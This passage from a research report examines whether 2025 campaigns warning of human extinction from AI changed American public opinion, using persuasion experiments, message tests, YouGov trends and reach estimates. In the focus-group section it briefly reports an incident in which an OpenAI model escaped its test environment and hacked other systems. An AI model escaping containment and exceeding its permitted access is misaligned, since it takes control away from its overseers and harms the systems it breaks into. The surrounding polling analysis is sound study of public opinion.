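The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people did not change their answer after an hour on the subject. Estimates changed most among people who had previously heard little or nothing about the arguments. That is encouraging for a campaign that can reach such people, but they made up only 16 of the 89 participants. Only two "experts" lowered their estimates.

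Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. About half of the 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and both researchers took part in the event they were evaluating. The average rise is similar to the Observatory's, but neither test can show how much answers would have risen without the warning.

### Arguments that moved few people

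A control message can show how much of a change comes from the argument itself. Nathan Young and a colleague used one in a 2024 poll for AI Impacts, a research group. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls it a "small and scrappy poll". Participants estimated the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment from very advanced AI, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. One of the eleven was the control, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

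In the main round, 20% of about 500 participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a gap that large, roughly 100 people against 75, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 points. Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling, and it was better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments.

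In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. Estimates rose overall when the researchers removed the counterarguments. This suggests that counterarguments can cancel or reverse the effect of a warning, but the rounds were small and separate, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison would provide. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, probably because it put experts' own estimate at around 5%, below the median participant's starting estimate of 11%.

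Warnings about timing have produced a clearer null result. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and gave them different forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts ranged from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. The experiment was about jobs rather than extinction, but it is a reason to doubt that the dates in a scenario like *AI 2027* would by themselves change many people's views on policy.

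### Jobs, children and a real incident

The Seismic Foundation wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. Trippenbach and colleagues report that each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random.

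Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures preference between messages, so it can't show whether any of them changes minds. Respondents had to choose some messages and reject others, even if all 18 or none of them were convincing. Judging a theme by three messages is also unreliable, because one unpopular message can pull down the average, as a message about AI therapy did for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that reluctance to think about death weakens warnings about AI.

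Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, measured change in a different outcome, support for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example it prints promises guaranteed jobs and health care, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. It opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that this figure has "no credible empirical basis". The objection bears more on whether anyone should use the message than on whether it works, since a false claim can still persuade people. The example doesn't mention extinction, and a message that wins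 votes for a party may not win support for a ban.

The Institute for Family Studies, which wants stricter regulation of AI, also left extinction out of its tests. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. In it, 60% agreed with an unattributed quotation from Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment in building AI, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Toscano and Stone also randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, and found that both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children.

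Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that people's responses to extinction warnings depend on what else they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions while listening to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

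Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. It also found that participants supported six specific policies, none of them a ban on superintelligence, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included risk testing and a "kill switch".

None of the tests described here reports the effect of an extinction warning on support for a ban. The closest finding in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is that people aware of the risk often support a government-mandated pause, as do some who are unaware. This is a correlation, which could arise because people who already favour strict regulation pay more attention to warnings.

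### From a forced reading to a whole country

Researchers pay participants in an experiment to read a message. Outside the experiment, most people will never see a given article or video, and many who do will scroll past. A message's effect on national opinion also depends on whether people believe it, what they hear from the other side, and how long any change lasts.

People disagree with extinction warnings for several reasons, and a more frightening headline does little to address them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought it would remain under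 human control.

It is unknown how long the effects last, because there are no reported follow-ups with the same people days or weeks later. Evidence from elections suggests that such effects can fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomised the timing of television advertisements in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, and reported in a 2011 paper that the advertisements had strong but short-lived effects on voters' preferences.

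A simple formula combines these factors:

national shift = share of adults exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that remains.

The numbers below are an illustration based on the 0.25-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's third study, not an estimate of what any campaign achieved. The average on a five-point scale equals 1 plus the shares of people answering at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. A rise of 0.25 therefore means that these four shares rose by 25 percentage points in total, or 6.25 points each if the rise was even. So the headlines might move about 6 in 100 readers across any one threshold on the scale, such as the one between "unlikely" and "likely".

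| Adults exposed | National shift if the whole effect remains | National shift if a quarter remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100% | 6.3 points | 1.6 points |

(A quarter would remain if, for instance, the message were half as convincing outside the survey and half of its effect had faded by the time of the poll.)

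The message would have to reach 91% of adults and lose none of its effect to produce a national shift of 5.7 points, the margin of error on a change between two YouGov surveys. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a video ControlAI paid for in 2025 drew 1.6 million views. If every view came from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 0.6% of them, and the national shift would be 0.04 points.

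The calculation could be too low for a long campaign, because it assumes that people see five headlines only once. People may see a warning many times, hear it from friends or see a politician take it up, and a book or an hour's discussion may persuade them more than headlines do. The calculation could also be too high, because people who choose to watch a video about AI risk are often worried already. At Harvard, 93% of those surveyed agreed before the talk that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

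## Can a change be credited to the 2025 campaigns?

Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%. The scenario *AI 2027* came out between the two polls and could have caused the rise. If it did, the rise should have followed its release, concern about extinction should have risen more than other worries about AI, and the scenario should have reached enough people to change a national poll result. Advocacy would also have to be a better explanation than other developments that year, such as the spread of chatbots and fake videos.

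### Whether opinion moved after the campaigns

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in September and October, too late to have caused the June result. The popular YouTube video about *AI 2027*, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), was also too late, because it came out on 9 July, nine days after YouGov finished its June interviews. That leaves the written scenario and the publicity around it as possible causes.

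YouGov asked about AI's effects on society more often than it asked about extinction, which helps to narrow down the dates.

| Between these YouGov surveys | What appeared | Concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and March 2025 | None of the three campaigns | +1 point | +6 points |
| March and late April 2025 | *AI 2027* | +6 from March to June | +1 |
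| Late April and June 2025 | None of the three campaigns | (included above) | +6 |
| June and early August 2025 | The *AI 2027* video | No figure | −2 |
| June 2025 and spring 2026 | The video, the book and the Statement | +2 | −1 |

Expectations for society worsened by 6 points before any of the campaigns began, so the campaigns can't have started the decline. Expectations then barely moved in the three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, although Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. They worsened by another 6 points later in the spring. Each change has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the timing within the spring is uncertain. *AI 2027* could also have had a delayed effect, since a warning may take months to spread.

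After June, the campaigns became more prominent, but opinion changed little. The 2-point rise in extinction worry by the following spring could easily be chance. But the campaigns could have had an effect of 3 or 4 points that went undetected because of the margin of error, or that faded before YouGov asked again.

YouGov's polls for *The Economist* show no general surge of pessimism about AI in the months around the Statement. In February 2026, 45% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 63% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and neither result had changed significantly since September 2025 (YouGov 2026). This is weak evidence about extinction campaigning, since a person can become convinced that AI might kill everyone without changing their mind about jobs. The September poll may also have taken place after the book came out.

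In October, Yahoo/YouGov began interviewing the day after the Statement's launch and found that 53% of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity. The topline gives no earlier result for that question, so it doesn't show whether 53% was unusually high or whether the Statement had any effect. Bryson Gillette interviewed people two weeks after the book appeared, and its results have no earlier comparison either.

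High figures were possible before both events. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed from 30 July to 4 August were concerned about AI dominating humans. The question offered three levels of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) but only one option for a lack of concern ("not at all concerned"), which probably raised the total. If Verasight had first asked this question in late October, readers would probably have mistaken the result for an effect of the Statement.

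### Whether extinction worry rose more than other worries

A campaign about extinction should raise worry about extinction more than other worries about AI. If people were becoming more negative about AI in general, many different worries should have risen together. YouGov repeated enough questions between March and June 2025 to compare these two explanations.

| Subject | Answer counted | March | June | Change | Odds multiplied by |
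|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% | 43% | +6 | 1.28 |
| Effects on society | Negative | 40% | 47% | +7 | 1.33 |
| Accuracy of information | Little or no trust in AI | 43% | 50% | +7 | 1.33 |
| Dependence on technology | Very concerned | 45% | 50% | +5 | 1.22 |
| Loss of creativity and drive | Very concerned | 44% | 49% | +5 | 1.22 |
| Video and audio deepfakes | Very concerned | 58% | 63% | +5 | 1.23 |
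| Less face-to-face contact | Very concerned | 41% | 46% | +5 | 1.23 |

The rise in extinction worry looks ordinary compared with the rises in other concerns about AI. It was one point larger than the rise in strong concern about deepfakes and one point smaller than the rise in distrust of AI's accuracy, which the extinction campaigns were unlikely to affect.

This comparison is flawed because the figures use different cut-offs. Someone who went from "not very" to "somewhat" concerned would add to the extinction figure but not to the deepfake figure, which counts only people who were very concerned. The fairest comparison would use "very concerned" throughout, but YouGov's article gives that figure for extinction only in June, when it was 16%.

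The last column partly corrects for the problem. Odds are the share of people who gave a particular answer divided by the share who did not, so 37% corresponds to odds of 0.37 ÷ 0.63 = 0.59. Under a common statistical model of rating scales, if everyone becomes more worried by the same amount, the odds are multiplied by the same number wherever the cut-off lies. On this measure too, worry about extinction rose by a middling amount.

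There are two more reasons for caution. YouGov's article names only four of the fifteen harms it asked about in March. If it picked those four because they had risen most, the average worry rose by less than 5 points and extinction worry would stand out more. The surveys were also too small to detect a modest difference between two rises. The margin of error for that difference would be about 8 points if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. It is smaller in practice, because people who worry about one harm tend to worry about others, but an extra rise of a few points in extinction worry could still go undetected.

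Unlike some other worries, workers' concern about their jobs did not rise. In June 2025, 35% were concerned about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI, the same as in July 2023 and March 2024. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Fear of job losses therefore doesn't seem to have made opinion more negative that spring.

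### How many people the campaigns reached

None of the surveys described here asked people whether they had heard of *AI 2027*, the book or the Statement. The only substitutes are counts of visits or copies, which are cruder and don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The *AI 2027* website had about a million early visitors, and the United States has roughly 270 million adults. Even if every visitor had been an American adult who arrived unconcerned and left concerned, the national figure would have risen by about 0.4 points, not 6. Another 166,000 people watched an interview about the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which would add less than 0.1 points under the same assumptions.

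Most of any effect must therefore have come from people who heard about the scenario second-hand. Kokotajlo discussed it on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but nobody has measured how many people such coverage reached. If it reached a fifth of American adults, it would have had to make 30% of them newly concerned to raise national worry by 6 points. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, five alarming headlines might have moved about 6% of readers across a threshold, and those readers had agreed to read them.

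The video reached far more people. Chana Messinger (2025) reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that by late December it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit that made it, had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The average view lasted about nine minutes, or 29% of the video.

If each view had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 3.3% of American adults. If 6% of those viewers had become newly concerned, the national figure would have risen by 0.2 percentage points. The actual US audience must have been smaller, because some viewers were abroad and some watched more than once. Messinger acknowledges that 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour.

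Sales of the book are harder to establish. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong discussion, lists the book as seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. Before publication, Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that, according to the publishers, about 10,000 pre-orders would give it a good chance of making the list and 20,000 "would be a big deal". The book could therefore have made the list with one copy sold for every 13,000 to 27,000 American adults. Reviews and interviews presumably reached many more people than the book did.

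Much of the public hasn't heard even widely discussed facts about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Chatbot users may encounter this problem in an ordinary week, so far fewer people had probably heard of a particular book or open letter.

Pew found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, as reported by New Space Economy (2025). But most of that period came before the campaigns, and what people heard could have been about AI in homework, chip companies or new phones.

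Even if a survey had found more worry among people who had heard of the campaigns, it would not have shown that the campaigns caused the worry. In late 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, concern about extinction was already 13 points higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI than among the public as a whole, according to MarketingProfs. Such people were also more likely to come across a book on the subject.

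People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned about it and also more excited. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited about AI, by 44% to 12%.

Before Soares's talk at Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much audience members had read or heard about extinction arguments and how likely they thought extinction was. This is slight evidence against a lasting effect of exposure, but newcomers to the subject who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually worried to begin with.

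### Other possible causes

More people used AI over the course of 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. But regular users tend to like AI more. In June 2025, 27% of people who used it at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of the whole public. Weekly users were about a third of the public, which implies a figure of around 56% for everyone else. In October, 85% of chatbot users told Yahoo/YouGov that chatbots were helpful, and only 15% described their experience as mostly negative.

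Wider use should therefore have improved opinion, unless the newer users were more reluctant than the early ones, perhaps because a school or employer expected them to use AI. People may also have seen more of AI's mistakes as they used it, which would help explain why distrust of its accuracy rose by 7 points that spring. However, Quinnipiac found that trust in AI's information was largely unchanged over the year.

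AI-made content would better explain a change in the spring of 2025, since strong concern about deepfakes rose between March and June. In October, 55% of adults told Yahoo/YouGov that they saw such content every day or frequently, 59% said they saw it too often, and 56% had at some point mistaken it for something real. People who are repeatedly fooled may come to distrust AI in general and then express concern about any danger a pollster mentions, including extinction. This is plausible, but there are no earlier results for Yahoo/YouGov's questions about AI-made content, so they can't show whether annoyance with it rose at the same time as worry about extinction.

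Job fears are better documented, but they seem to have risen at a different time. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of workers concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. But in June 2025, a month after Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, YouGov found workers no more worried about their own jobs than in earlier years. YouGov's Economist polls also showed no significant change in expectations about jobs from September to February. Job fears could well explain some of the later worsening in Quinnipiac's results, but they are unlikely to explain the rise in extinction worry by June.

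Concern about children was already widespread in April 2025, when Quinnipiac University reported broad agreement about AI's effect on the youngest generation. That June, half of the adults Pew Research Center surveyed said AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would improve it. A year later, 61% of those surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said AI would have a negative impact on children's safety online.

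These worries are more common than fear of extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 79% were concerned about technology's effects on children's development and 84% about its effects on misinformation, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race. But these figures don't show whether the worries grew. Without a question about children that was asked in early 2025 and repeated later, nobody can say how much concern about children contributed to that year's change.

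The dispute over data centres had become intense by 2026. In March, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

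The previous autumn, 72% of respondents were already at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). But most of this evidence comes from after June 2025. Opposition to data centres also doesn't necessarily spread to AI as a whole. In the 2026 Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while expectations of AI's overall impact hardly changed.

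The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also warned of extinction from AI when they signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Kestin and Soares note that two months later, 70% of American voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute agreed with the statement's wording. Most voters therefore accepted an extinction warning nearly two years before *AI 2027*. It would be hard to separate the companies' influence from the campaigners', because campaigners quote the executives and journalists report both together.

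### The best case for an effect

A supporter of the campaigns can point out that extinction worry had been falling or flat for almost two years, but the first reading after *AI 2027* was higher, and the next one, in spring 2026, was higher still. The other causes had been building up for years, so they don't obviously explain why worry turned upwards in that quarter. The campaigns may also have had an effect that doesn't show up as a rise, by keeping worry level after June when it would otherwise have fallen, as it did after the spring of 2023.

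The best evidence that the campaigns had an effect is that more people now mention AI unprompted. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI among three possible causes of extinction rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in late 2025. Someone annoyed by fake videos might say they were "somewhat concerned" when a pollster brought up extinction, but that annoyance would be less likely to make them think of AI unprompted. They would first have to connect AI with human extinction, and the campaigns' main purpose was to get people to do that.

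Readers of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the LessWrong version of Otto's post, pointed out that the surveys miss people who know the argument but rank other dangers higher. Otto replied that few people have three other serious concerns about extinction, but four other dangers ranked above AI in YouGov's pick-list. Still, if this problem was about equally large in every survey, it would lower the percentages without creating a rise. Otto also wrote that the Observatory's questions about the probability of extinction usually showed similar trends.

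The 9-point rise is still weak evidence that the 2025 campaigns had an effect. Some or all of it may have come before *AI 2027*. Awareness had already doubled between December 2022 and April 2024, so it might have kept rising without the campaigns. Prolific's users were also probably more likely than most Americans to come across the scenario or the video, so the campaigns could have affected them but had only a small effect on the country as a whole.

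### The best case against

The public was this worried once before without the campaigns, when YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023. A sceptic could argue that worry dipped as chatbots became familiar, then returned to its earlier level as people saw more of AI's drawbacks. That would explain the return without crediting a book, a scenario or an open letter.

Gallup also found that attitudes improved until 2025 and then worsened, which fits this account. Semafor linked the reversal to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms, and Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity with AI grew among all age groups over the same period. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributed the backlash to jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment, without mentioning extinction. The Semafor and Axios explanations are journalists' untested interpretations, but these journalists have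 no stake in playing down the campaigns.

Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no change over time in concern about AI in daily life, so it is hard to argue that the campaigns turned the public against AI in general. Beliefs about extinction could still have changed without affecting this measure.

*AI 2027* forecasts that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem in 2027, even after AI systems become capable hackers. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended that forecast by noting that Gallup's figure is hard to move and that climate change had recently scored 1%. They were forecasting how many people would rank AI as the top problem, not how many would worry about it, but the same reasoning applies to a campaign that hopes to change national opinion within a few months.

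The case against crediting the campaigns is stronger for the period up to June than for the autumn. Up to June, the only campaign was a scenario with a small direct audience, and other worries rose about as much as worry about extinction. For the autumn, the case rests mostly on a lack of evidence, because YouGov did not repeat its extinction question until the following spring.

### A survey that could have settled it

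Researchers could have answered the question with a panel survey that began in early March 2025. They would have asked the same randomly recruited people identical questions about extinction, deepfakes, jobs, children and electricity bills before and after each campaign. Using the same answer scale for every question would have removed the problem of different cut-offs.

After each campaign, the researchers would also have asked which of several books, videos and open letters people had heard of. The list would have included an invented title, because some people claim to recognise things they have never heard of. The share who chose it would have shown roughly how much to discount the other answers.

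The Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey shows that much of this is practical. The center questioned 93% of its winter respondents again in the summer. Among these 1,241 people, the margin of error on the change in opposition to local data centres was 3.6 percentage points, so a panel of that size can detect a large change on one subject.

The panel would be too small to study a book that few people had heard of. If 10% of the panel knew of it, the researchers would be comparing about 124 people with 1,117 others. Judging by Annenberg's margins, the changes in the two groups would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take a panel of about 7,500 people.

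Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) describes an online panel that tracks attitudes daily. If such a panel had been asked about extinction throughout the year, the results might have shown whether worry jumped after 16 September or 22 October and how long the jump lasted. But other AI news in the same week could also have caused a jump, and people who were already becoming worried might have sought out the book.

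Random assignment would deal with both problems. Before publication, the researchers could have chosen half the panel at random and sent those people a free copy of the book or a link to the video. They would then have divided the difference between the two halves by the difference in exposure:

effect on those persuaded to look = (change among people invited − change among others) ÷ (share exposed among people invited − share exposed among others).

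Suppose worry rose by 3 points more in the invited half, and 40% of that half watched the video compared with 5% of the other half. The effect on people who watched because of the invitation would be 3 ÷ (0.40 − 0.05), or about 8.6 points. This assumes the invitation changed opinions only by getting people to watch.

Multiplying that effect by the share of the uninvited half who had watched anyway would give a rough estimate of how much the video changed national opinion. With these invented numbers, the estimate would be 8.6 × 0.05, or about 0.4 points. It would leave out people who heard about the video from friends or the news. To include them, researchers could have promoted the campaign in randomly chosen cities and compared opinion there with opinion elsewhere, much as Gerber and colleagues did with television advertisements in Texas.
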